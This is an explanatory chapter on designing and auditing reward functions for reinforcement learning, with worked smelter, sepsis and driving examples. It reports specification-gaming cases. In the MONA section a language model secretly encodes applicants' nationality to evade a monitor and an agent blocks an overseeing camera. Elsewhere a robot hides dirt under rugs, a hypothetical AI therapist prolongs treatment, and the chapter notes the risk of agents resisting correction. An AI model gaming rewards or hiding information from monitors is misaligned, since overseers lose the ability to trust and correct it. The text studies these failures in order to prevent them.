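Shi and Knox warn against rewarding how a system does a task, because this builds in people's assumptions about the right method. They also advise replacing an outcome that can't be observed during training with one of its causes. These recommendations seem to conflict, since a cause of the outcome is usually a means to it.

If the records show the outcome in time and the system's actions visibly affect it, as with 90-day survival in sepsis, the designer should reward the outcome itself. A SOFA score may still help the system learn, but it shouldn't change which treatment counts as best. Even 90-day survival can be a surrogate if patients also care about how they live years later.

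At the smelter, the designer has to base the reward on a cause of the deaths, because nobody can link the deaths to particular days. The weight on that cause should equal its estimated effect on deaths, whatever people think of the method. Suppose the reward deducts $19,318 for late deaths on each day the scrubber is off. If the smelter switches to ore that produces half as much dust, the late deaths should cost only $9,659 a day, and bypassing the scrubber becomes the better choice. The controller keeps running the scrubber because the deduction is still $19,318. A charge of $9,659 per tonne of dust would adjust to the new ore automatically, and it would also count the dust that escapes when the scrubber is on but broken.

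A stand-in that is closer to the deaths in the chain of causes misses fewer of the ways the action can affect them. For example, dust in the air people breathe is closer than dust in the chimney because it also depends on the wind. But air monitors in the city also pick up dust from traffic, and the smelter's share may be too small to detect. In that case, the designer can measure dust in the chimney and use a weather model to estimate how much reaches people.

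### Putting the uncertainty into the reward

A surrogate may look reliable until the controller does something new. Return to the filter that stops 90% of the dust but none of the gas, and suppose that two models fit the past records equally well:

| Model | Late deaths per ordinary bypass day | Late deaths per bypass day with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dust causes all the deaths | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
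| Dust and gas each cause half | 0.002 | 0.0011 |

The models' predictions match for everything the smelter has done before, so a margin of error based on past days would be far too small for the filter. The designer has to calculate the uncertainty separately for each action.

Suppose a day with the filter saves $10,000 compared with running the scrubber, and causes the same lake damage and immediate risk as any other bypass day. With late deaths priced as before, the reward for using the filter is $6,055 if only dust kills and −$2,638 if gas does half the harm. If both models are equally likely, the average reward is about $1,700, so a controller that maximises the expected return uses the filter. It does so whenever the probability of the gas model is below 70%.

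A more cautious designer can use the higher estimate of deaths whenever the models disagree about an action, and the controller then runs the scrubber. This protects people from an untested surrogate, but it can block real improvements. A study that settled the question would be worth up to about $1,300 a day, because the smelter could then use the filter only if it was safe.

Often the designer suspects that the surrogate misses something but has no second model. Athey and colleagues show how to turn an assumed limit on the unmeasured effect into a range for the late outcome. The designer can also calculate how large the unmeasured effect would have to be to change the decision. If the dust model is otherwise right, the filter is worth using unless unmeasured effects cause more than about 0.0006 deaths a day, and a toxicologist can judge whether the gas could plausibly do that.

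## Training and acting before the results are in

Even a correct reward function is hard to learn from if most of the reward comes late, because the learner has to work out which decisions produced it. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. The AI Clinician's records contained up to 18 decisions for each death or survival, and a factory controller may make thousands before the yearly accounts provide a single total.

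### Why delay adds noise

Suppose that one action at the smelter improves the result by $1,000, and that chance moves each day's result up or down by about $5,000. The controller knows what an ordinary day brings. If it sees only the total for n days, chance moves that total by about $5,000 × √n. For the effect to be twice as large as the random variation in the average, the controller needs

(2 × 5,000 × √n / 1,000)² = 100n tries

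That is 100 tries with daily results but 36,500 with yearly totals, and each of those takes a simulated year. Most learning algorithms also try random actions on the other days, which adds more noise.

Many algorithms reduce the noise by estimating the value of each state, which is the expected return from that state onward, and adjusting each estimate towards the estimate for the next state. But in the simplest version, the effect of a late reward on these estimates moves back only one step per run. If the reward comes 1,000 steps after the action that caused it, it takes about 1,000 runs to affect the estimate for that action.

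### Moving the reward back to the action

In 2019 Jose Arjona-Medina, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues published an early remedy called RUDDER, short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards". They train a neural network to predict a run's final return from what has happened so far, then reward each step with the change in that prediction.

Suppose the network predicts a return of 100 for a year at the smelter. On day 40 the controller skips the scrubber's maintenance, and the prediction falls to 60. The scrubber fails on day 200, which the prediction already accounted for, and the year ends with a return of 60. RUDDER assigns a reward of 100 to the first step, −40 to day 40 and 0 to day 200, so the penalty falls on the day the controller skipped the maintenance.

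If g₁, g₂ and so on are the predictions after each step, the new rewards add up to the last one:

g₁ + (g₂ − g₁) + (g₃ − g₂) + … + (g_T − g_{T−1}) = g_T

A final correction covers any gap between g_T and the actual return, so every run keeps its total reward and the best policy stays the same. In the original experiments, RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods on simple tasks with long delays. On Atari video games, it helped most where points come late, as in Bowling.

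RUDDER's network needs examples of success, which are rare in hard tasks, so its successor, Align-RUDDER, finds the steps that a few human demonstrations have in common. Randomized return decomposition trains a model to give each step a reward so that the rewards add up to the observed return, and it uses random samples of steps to keep long runs manageable. For language models, GRPO in its usual form gives every word of an answer the same advantage instead of dividing the credit among them.

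All these methods learn from runs whose results are known. They can trace a bad year back to day 40, but they can't trace deaths that occur 15 years after the run. The smelter's designer needs the dose-response model to attribute those deaths to the day of the bypass.

### Extra reward that leaves the best policy alone

Reward shaping, by contrast, adds something to the reward. The safe way to do it comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

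F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run from state s₀ to state s_T, the discounted extras are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The potential of s₁ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does that of every later state except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) puts it in a formula, the new return G′ is

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

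The controller's policy doesn't affect the starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

If the task ends, the designer must set the potential of every final state to zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Otherwise a controller can gain by ending the run in a state with a high potential. The discount factor in F must also match the one in the return, and the potential must stay fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that many current methods revise the extra reward during training. The classic result doesn't cover these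 methods, though other researchers have extended the proof to some potentials that change with time.

Now suppose the smelter's designer wants to teach the controller to repair the scrubber when it breaks, and adds a plain bonus of $5,000 per repair to its reward. Each breakdown costs $3,000 in total. The scrubber breaks twice a year with careful operation and 30 times with careless operation, so breakdowns cost the smelter $6,000 a year in the first case and $90,000 in the second. But with the bonus, each breakdown adds a net $2,000 to the controller's reward, so careful operation scores $4,000 and careless operation scores $60,000.

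The designer can instead give a working scrubber a potential of $5,000 and a broken one a potential of zero. With γ = 0.99, two days then look like this:

| What happens | Extra on day 1 | Extra on day 2 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubber keeps working | −$50 | −$50 | −$99.50 |
| Scrubber breaks, then the controller repairs it | −$5,000 | +$4,950 | −$99.50 |

The controller still gets an immediate reward for the repair, but it has already paid for the breakdown.

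A simulated bicycle from 1998 failed in the same way as the system in Knox's grid example. Its designers rewarded it for moving closer to its destination, and it learned to ride in circles. Ng and colleagues trace several such bugs to extra rewards that don't have the potential-based form. They also prove that any other extra reward that depends only on the step can change the best policy in some environment, so a designer who uses one needs to know enough about the environment to rule this out.

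Safe shaping also preserves the errors in the reward it is added to. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated robot using reward from a sensor that counted cells without visible dirt, with a distance-based potential to guide it to the dirt. The robot covered dirt with rugs and scored 23 out of 24 on the sensor, but it never took any dirt to the bin. The experiment used one small grid with one layout, though we expect the same result elsewhere because of the proof.

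### Means treated as ends

The repair bonus fails because it rewards a means as if it were an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how small such a confusion can be and still ruin the result. Their example has three states:

| State | True reward per step | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday state | 0 | Stay, or try to move on, which works with a small probability ε |
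| Stepping stone | −1 | Stay, or move to the goal |
| Goal | M, a large number | Return to the everyday state |

The best policy always moves on. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, it spends about 100 steps in the everyday state, then one on the stepping stone and one at the goal. It earns 99 over 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

Suppose the designer gives the stepping stone a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. The full cycle now earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step. A controller that maximizes this average therefore stays there forever, and its average true reward is −1 per step, the worst any policy can achieve.

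Even a reward of 5 is more than it takes. The stepping stone has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is one step away. In this example its value is about 97 higher than that of the everyday state. If the written reward is a blend of 97% true reward and 3% value, the stepping stone scores

0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97 = 1.94

while the full cycle scores about 1 per step, so staying on the stepping stone wins. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small the share of value is, the same thing happens if M is large enough and ε small enough.

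The paper names two properties of the environment that cause this. States with a high reward are hard to visit often, and the system can visit some states with a high value but a poor reward without limit. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Completing the level ends it, but a player can stand on the ladder indefinitely. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

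The blend causes trouble because it rewards the controller for the value itself again at every step. It would do no harm if it rewarded only the change in value from one step to the next. That reward is potential-based, and a controller that stays where it is gets nothing from it.

Designers can make this mistake when they write a reward by hand or when they learn one from people's choices. Someone who compares two short clips of a system at work will usually prefer the one that seems to be leading to a good outcome, but the standard method assumes that people judge only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step and people choose based on what they expect to happen afterward, this method learns the value function instead of the reward. The smelter questions in an earlier section avoid most of this problem because they list the final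 savings and deaths, which leaves people little to anticipate.

The theorem about severe failure covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of a blend to be too narrow for real tasks. Their realistic example is a hypothetical AI therapist that treats compulsive hand-washing and earns reward whenever a patient resists the urge for a minute. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist may score highest by repeating the one-minute exercise for years.

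### Letting an overseer judge the future

If a system plans many steps ahead for a flawed reward, it can find a plan that no one anticipated. *MONA*, from Google DeepMind, removes the long-range planning from training. In Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, the name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training favours the action with the highest sum of

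immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate before the results are in. Rewards from later steps don't count towards the current action, so training doesn't reinforce an action for making a later trick possible.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In each comparison both methods received exactly the same feedback, and only the distance over which rewards counted was different:

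| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Very easy tests, and programs that pass them but fail on better ones | Lower measured reward, but better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan | Summaries that secretly convey the nationality | Roughly the best decisions possible without the nationality |
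| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocks the camera with a box and scores twice | Pushes in one box and leaves the camera alone |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In the loan task, nationality predicted the right answer every time, and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model with ordinary training described the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers swapped the nationalities in the applications, that model's decisions got much worse, while those of the model trained with MONA didn't change.

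*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for the camera task from data that the original team released. With a neural network as the controller, ordinary training ended with the trick in 91.5% of runs and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, 99.9% of runs ended with the intended behaviour and none with the trick.

The approval in that comparison came from a perfect overseer, but Heath also tried using trained models as overseers. The best of these runs also showed no trick, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. Heath trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the controller may not have had time to learn.

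The result for programs has a weakness too. In an interview with the AI safety podcaster Daniel Filan, David Lindner of the MONA team said that a language model rated the tests. It was told to judge only whether they were correct, but it probably also rated thorough tests higher. If the rater had ignored thoroughness, nothing in MONA would have discouraged easy tests, and the team didn't try such a rater. However, both methods used the same rater, so its bias toward thorough tests doesn't explain why only ordinary training went wrong.

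MONA lowers performance. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who didn't see the point of the move wouldn't have approved it. Filan doubts the example, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and Lindner thinks people can evaluate plans far better than any they could invent. Nobody has yet measured how much MONA lowers performance on a hard task. Its designers didn't recommend it for the systems of the time, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' tricks.

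Approval has to rest on whether a plan makes sense to the overseer, rather than on its observed results. Farquhar and colleagues tried using results in the loan task. They passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model and based approval on the resulting decision. The secret signals came back, because summaries that conveyed the nationality led to better decisions.

### When the overseer can't see ahead either

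The smelter's reward already works much like MONA, because it charges the estimated late deaths on the day of the bypass, so the result depends on that estimate. An overseer who doesn't know about the toxic gas will approve the filter that stops only the dust. The controller can then cause harm in a single step, without any trick. MONA prevents plans that nobody understands, but it can't prevent harm from ordinary actions with unknown late effects.

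Filan and Lindner discussed a more awkward case, based on an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an overseer correctly predicts that a plan will score well without seeing why. For example, someone might approve a new company structure because it will clearly be profitable, and miss that the profit comes from something shady. This happens only if the overseer understands the plan well enough to predict the profit but not well enough to see its source and reject the plan. Lindner considers such partial understanding unlikely for a person thinking a plan through, but agrees that it could happen if approval came from a prediction market, where some traders spot the profit and bet on it.

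Overseers can still learn from experience without basing approval on the controller's own results. At the smelter, they can use studies of dust and gas from other towns, which the controller cannot influence.

### Acting before the objective is clear

Sometimes the designer knows that better information is coming. A court may be about to set the price of a death, or a town may vote next year on what its lake is worth. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe this as a game between an assistant and a person. The assistant starts with a list of possible reward functions and their probabilities. At some later time, which its actions can't affect, the person reveals the true one. Until then the assistant should maximise the sum of two parts:

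expected reward before the answer + expected value of the best it can do after the answer

The second part measures how well the assistant's position serves the whole range of possible objectives. An idle taxi driver does something similar by waiting where many different passengers might appear. If the answer arrives with the same probability p at every step, the assistant can use an ordinary reward function:

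(1 − p) × average reward of the state + p × average best return from the state

together with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Both averages run over the possible objectives.

Turner and colleagues used this idea to evaluate an existing method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue randomly chosen goals. In two small grid worlds, they revealed a new objective after ten steps and compared the agent's total score with that of an agent without the penalty. Over 1,000 random objectives, the penalised agent scored higher 78% of the time in a world where it could push a crate into a corner permanently. It scored higher only 49% of the time in the other world, where the danger was bumping into a person. They don't know why the results differed between the two worlds.

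The designer still has to supply the list of possible objectives, and an outcome that none of them covers gets no protection. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent that keeps its own options open may do so by stopping people from correcting it.

### Irreversible damage and the value of waiting

Environmental economists had made a similar argument decades earlier. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knew how much people would value it. If development is permanent and better information will arrive later, comparing average benefits with average costs favours development too often. This is true even for someone who doesn't mind risk, because developing now gives up the chance to use that information.

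Suppose the smelter could save $10 million per decade by dumping its waste in the lake, but this would permanently kill the lake. The town is planning for the next two decades. The lake is worth either $2 million or $16 million per decade, with equal probability, and a study will show which by the end of the first decade. To keep the arithmetic short, we don't discount future values.

On average the lake is worth $9 million per decade, so dumping seems to gain $1 million per decade, or $2 million over two decades. If the town waits, it gains nothing in the first decade. In the second, it dumps only if the lake turns out to be worth $2 million per decade. That has a 50% chance of happening and would gain the town $8 million, so waiting is worth $4 million on average.

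The advantage of waiting depends on both the permanent damage and the study:

| Situation | Dump now | Wait one decade |
|---|---|---|
| Damage is permanent, and the study is done | $2 million | $4 million |
| Damage is permanent, and there is no study | $2 million | $1 million |
| The lake recovers after each decade, and the study is done | $5 million | $4 million |

The study is worth $3 million if the lake is alive, because it raises the gain from waiting from $1 million to $4 million, and nothing if the lake is dead. Economists call this $3 million the quasi-option value. Turner and colleagues' two parts give the same totals. Dumping earns $1 million before the study's results arrive and leaves a position worth $1 million, while waiting earns nothing and leaves a position worth $4 million.

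A controller trained on the average value of the lake would dump the waste. The designer can prevent this by training it on simulated runs in which the study's result arrives after ten years and the controller can respond to it. It is simpler to add $3 million to the price of killing the lake in the first decade. The reward for dumping is then 10 − 9 − 3 = −$2 million, which is the difference between the two plans.

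Discounting the second decade weakens the case for waiting, but only a rate above about 11.6% a year would reverse it here. Spending the town can't recover also counts against waiting. If keeping the waste out of the lake requires $3 million of equipment with no resale value, dumping now gains $5 million and is better than waiting.

Human deaths are permanent, like the death of a lake, so the same reasoning applies to the smelter's filter. But the town gains from waiting only if somebody studies the gas in the meantime.

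## Checking a reward function before it is used

A designer can find many errors in a reward function with pencil and paper, though finding out whether the smelter's gas is dangerous takes a study. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, which they developed for driving, but nearly all of them also work for other tasks and for rewards learned from people's choices.

| Check | What to do | When it fails |
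|---|---|---|
| 1. Shaping | Mark every term that rewards a way of acting instead of an outcome | Nobody can show that a marked term leaves the best policy unchanged |
| 2. Order of preference | Calculate the returns of two trajectories that everyone would rank the same way | The worse trajectory has the higher return |
| 3. Risk | Find the gamble that scores the same as doing nothing | The reward accepts more risk than people do |
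| 4. Loopholes | Take odd behaviour from a trained system, remove the odd part and compare the returns | The odd version scores higher |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Compare the terms with the full list of outcomes | An outcome has no term |
| 6. Duplicates | Write next to each term which outcomes it measures | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| 7. Trial and error | Record every change to the reward and the reason for it | Somebody changed the reward only to make a system perform better |
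| 8. Incomplete description | Write down the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step and what ends a run | One of these is missing |

A reward function that fails any of checks 1 to 5 has a flaw, while failing any of checks 6 to 8 is a warning. Only the loophole check needs a trained system.

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to the 19 driving publications mentioned in the first section and examined 10 of them closely. Eight of the 13 rewards with shaping were in this group, and none of the eight came with an argument that the shaping was safe. In one racing game, the designers reported that the car drove worse lines because its reward kept it in the middle of the track. All 10 rewards lacked at least one outcome that matters in driving, though this depends on the reviewers' own list of such outcomes. Only one of the 10 publications described its task completely.

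### A crash and a parked car

Suppose a car earns 1 point for each step towards its destination and loses 1 point if it crashes. If it takes four steps and then crashes, its return is

1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3

An example reward function from Knox's slides gives 0 to a car that stays parked. It ranks a crash above staying parked, which is enough to reject it.

The designer should repeat the sum with the settings that training will use. With a crash penalty of 5 and no discounting, the same drive has a return of −1, so the reward function passes. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the progress adds 3.44 and the crash, which comes last, subtracts only 3.28. The return is positive, so the reward function again favors the crash. Knox also warns about clipping, which limits every reward to a fixed range. If that range is −1 to 1, a crash penalty of 1,000,000 is reduced to 1, the same size as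 a reward of 1 for arriving.

Knox and colleagues compared the total reward, without discounting, for a car that crashes halfway to its destination with the total for one that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the 10 publications they examined closely contained enough information for this check, and seven of those nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total.

One of the seven reward functions, from a system called CIRL, subtracts 100 points for hitting another vehicle but adds the car's speed in kilometres per hour every tenth of a second. At 60 km/h, the car earns back those 100 points in less than two tenths of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate that the drive that ends in a crash scores 16,900, even after further penalties for crossing into the opposite lane.

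### Kilometres per collision

A reward can rank the crash below the parked car and still accept far too many crashes. To check this, the designer finds the probability of arriving, p, at which the reward function is neutral between parking and driving:

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

At this probability there are p / (1 − p) successful trips for every crash. The trip with the crash covers only half the distance, so

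kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on an 8 km trip and loses 100 points if it crashes. Arriving scores 8, crashing halfway scores 4 − 100 = −96, and parking scores 0. Driving and parking have the same expected score when the probability of arriving is 96/104, or 12 successful trips per crash, which is 12 × 8 + 4 = 100 km per collision. With 1 point per kilometre and nothing for parking, this break-even distance in kilometres always equals the penalty. A designer who wants at least 100,000 km between collisions therefore needs a penalty of 100,000.

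Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the two rewards that had ranked the crash below the parked car, one for crossing intersections and the other for LeTS-Drive, the system that drives through crowds:

| Reward | Parked | Arrival | Crash | p | Kilometres per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | −1 | 0.8 | −10.1 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| LeTS-Drive | −120 | −31.4 | −2,342 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

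The appendix gives the return of the LeTS-Drive crash as about −516, a figure that leaves out the car's speed, but the reported probability matches a return of −2,342.

For comparison, they estimated how far American drivers travel per collision reported to the police. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. Even LeTS-Drive's reward, the most cautious, would favour driving with a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. People don't report every minor collision, so the real gap is smaller, but unreported collisions can hardly explain a factor of 2,000. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

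The result for LeTS-Drive also depends on how long the calculation penalizes the parked car for lost time, which is 120 seconds here. The result would be 3.2 km per collision with 60 seconds and 0.4 km with 240 seconds, so the conclusion doesn't change.

A car trained with a realistic crash penalty might learn to stay parked, because it drives badly at the start of training. To prevent this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to the true value as the car improves. The second approach requires the designer to write down the true value first.

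The nine rewards date from 2017 to 2020, and the survey covers only work from before 2023, so its counts don't describe the driving systems of 2026. The calculations, however, work for any reward function.

### Tuning by trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 24 experts in reinforcement learning how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92% said by trial and error. Designers who work this way may end up with a reward function that works only with the algorithm and settings they used for testing. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely.

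Booth and colleagues tested for overfitting in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. The agent, a simulated creature that learns, has to spend as much time as possible without hunger. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. At each step, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its reward depends only on whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so a reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination. The researchers drew on 5,196 such functions and judged each by how much time the agents trained on it spent without hunger.

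Some reward functions that worked well under one discount factor, learning rate or algorithm worked badly under another. Rankings of the reward functions by results were largely unrelated across these settings.

Suppose, for example, that the smelter's designer trains the controller with a discount factor of 0.999 per day, so a death in 15 years keeps only 0.4% of its weight. The controller always bypasses the scrubber, so the designer raises the price of a death until the behaviour looks right, at about $1.9 billion. If a colleague later corrects the discount rate to 2% a year but leaves that price unchanged, the controller will run the scrubber even if doing so costs $2.8 million a day.

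Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for Hungry Thirsty. Of these, 68% overfitted their reward, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy differed substantially from what they wanted. Many had scored each situation by how good it looked, even though a learning algorithm adds up the scores over time.

Suppose an expert gives an agent 1 point per step for being fed, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both hungry and thirsty. The order is sensible, but these values favour an agent that never eats. An agent that eats for 10 steps, walks to the water for 5 and walks back for 5 averages (10 × 1 + 5 × 0 + 5 × 0.9) / 20 ≈ 0.73 points per step, while one that stays at the water and keeps drinking averages at least 0.81. Comparing these averages before training would reveal the mistake.

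Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune a shaping reward that is separate from the true one, and may change the true reward after seeing behaviour that reveals something people care about. In the smelter example, the designer learned nothing new about how bad a death is, so had no reason to increase the penalty for one.

### Tuning by language model

Language models can now do this tuning. A model writes several reward functions as computer code, the software trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compares six such methods on simulated robot tasks. It also tests 30 design choices on nine of the tasks, and only four clearly helped. One was to keep the version of a policy that scored highest on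 its own reward during training instead of the last version. The researchers combined a few simple choices to build two methods that ranked first and second across 21 tasks.

Higher scores didn't reliably mean better behaviour. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated how far each robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark's scores on simple arm movements (0.78), but only weakly on care tasks (0.36) and on human-shaped robots (0.26). Of 67 policies trained for human-shaped robots, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked on the spot. These earned about as much, so the benchmark's reward was at fault and not just the training.

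In one care task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The check for missing outcomes might have caught this, because it involves looking for anything in the reward that limits the force.

The study used only two raters, both from the research team, and covered only robots. But hopping backwards instead of walking is an obvious failure, so more raters would probably agree. A language model can try far more reward functions than a person can, so errors in the score it is trying to improve matter more.

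### Measuring agreement with people

The preference check compares two trajectories at a time. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which an earlier section used to score EARS, summarises many such comparisons. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced it as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

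The smelter's four policies from an earlier section provide an example. Suppose a resident ranks running the scrubber every day first, 100 days of bypass second, half power third and daily bypass last. The table scores the policies, in millions of dollars a year, at three prices per death and without discounting:

| Price of a death | Scrubber | 100 days | Half power | Daily bypass | Coefficient |
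|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 0 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.73 | −0.33 |
| $9 million | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.24 |
| $13 million | 0 | −0.8 | −2.4 | −2.92 | 1 |

At $8 million, the reward ranks two of the six pairs the same way as the resident and four the opposite way, which gives (2 − 4) / 6 = −0.33. At $9 million, it ranks two pairs the same way and one the opposite way, and ties the other three, which gives 1 / √(6 × 3) = 0.24.

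Every price above about $11.8 million gets a perfect score, even $1 billion, so comparing these four policies doesn't distinguish between such prices. Adding an option that saves $50 million and causes one death would help, because it is worth taking at a price of $13 million but not at $1 billion. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including trajectories with very different behaviour. The coefficient also works for gambles, so a designer can use it to test attitudes to risk.

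A reward function can have a high coefficient and still make a serious error, because every pair counts equally. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, and a reward function that gets only one pair wrong scores 0.97, even if its error is to rank the crash above the parked car. The designer should also check which pairs the reward function gets wrong.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between two ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Eleven practitioners saw a ranking of 12 trajectories that was presented as an expert's but calculated from the task's score. They picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings.

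In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of setting the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, using comparisons that one of the researchers had judged from video. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time for the six people who saw the coefficient and 20% for the five who didn't. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. People who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

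Muslimani and colleagues therefore also developed a way to train a reward function by directly maximising a smooth version of the coefficient. This method matched or beat the usual one, which uses the Bradley-Terry model, on three simulated tasks.

### Auditing a draft for the smelter

Suppose a colleague proposes this reward for each day at the smelter, with a discount factor of 0.999 per day:

savings in thousands of dollars − 10,000 × deaths − 4 × tonnes of dust

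The simulator runs long enough to include the late deaths, and each bypass day releases 2 tonnes of dust. The colleague explains that the dust term represents those deaths. Four questions are enough to find the main problems:

| Question | Answer for the draft |
|---|---|
| What is the implied price of a death? | 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million |
| How much weight does a death keep after 15 years? | 0.4%, so a late death counts as about $42,000 |
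| Which outcomes have no weight? | Damage to the lake, and illness |
| Which outcomes count twice? | Late deaths, once as deaths and once as dust |

The price looks reasonable on its own, which is why the designer has to check it together with the discount factor. The next table corrects the draft one step at a time. The saving is still $20,000 a day:

| Version | Harm of a bypass day | Controller's choice |
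|---|---|---|
| Draft | $8,094 | Bypass the scrubber |
| Discount rate changed to 2% a year | $22,870 | Run it |
| Dust term removed | $14,870 | Bypass it |
| Damage to the lake added | $16,870 | Bypass it |
| Price of a death raised to $13 million | $21,331 | Run it |

Once the discount rate is corrected, the scrubber runs, but only because the reward function counts the late deaths twice. A designer who wanted it to run might stop there. The last change is a choice for the people concerned rather than a correction of the same kind, since $10 million is also a defensible price per death. The reward function still has no term for illness. At $10 million per death, adding one would make running the scrubber the better choice if illness caused more than $3,130 of harm a day.

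For the smelter, the equivalent of kilometres per collision is the number of late deaths at which bypassing the scrubber and running it score equally. If everything else stays the same, the draft scores running the scrubber higher only when each year of daily bypass causes more than about 105 deaths. In the final version, that threshold is 0.68, slightly below the estimated 0.73 deaths. Residents can judge these figures without knowing about weights or discount factors.

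All these calculations assume that the estimate of 0.002 deaths per bypass day is correct. If the scrubber also removes a toxic gas that nobody has listed, the final version passes every check and still undercounts the deaths. The checks also compare only behaviour that somebody thought of, while a strongly optimised controller searches many policies that nobody has considered.

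## What optimisation does to the errors that remain

A controller that searches thousands of policies for the highest score tends to pick one whose score is too high. Suppose the smelter's designer compares 1,000 operating schedules by their simulated reward. The schedules' true values vary by about $1,000 a day around the average, as do the errors in the simulated reward, and both are normally distributed. The top schedule's simulated reward is about $4,600 a day above average, but its true value is only about $2,300 above average, because when value and error vary equally, error makes up half of the excess on average.

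| Schedules compared | Apparent gain of the winner | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2,200 | $1,100 |
| 1,000 | $4,600 | $2,300 |
| 1,000,000 | $6,900 | $3,400 |

More search still helps here, although the overestimate grows as fast as the true gain. The overestimate does harm if the designer relies on the score, for example by paying $3,000 a day to adopt the highest-scoring of 1,000 schedules.

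Adding options can also make the result worse. Suppose 500 schedules use familiar equipment, with errors of about $1,000, and another 500 use new equipment that the simulator models badly, with errors of about $3,000. The familiar schedule that scores highest is truly worth about $2,100 more than average. If the designer includes the new equipment, a schedule from that group almost always scores highest, and it is worth only about $1,000 more than average.

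Errors are heavy-tailed when very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose one schedule in 1,000 has an error above $1 million, perhaps because of a bug in the simulator, one in 10,000 has an error above $10 million, and so on. The schedule that scores highest out of 1,000 is then the one with the largest error, and on average it's worth about the same as a schedule picked at random.

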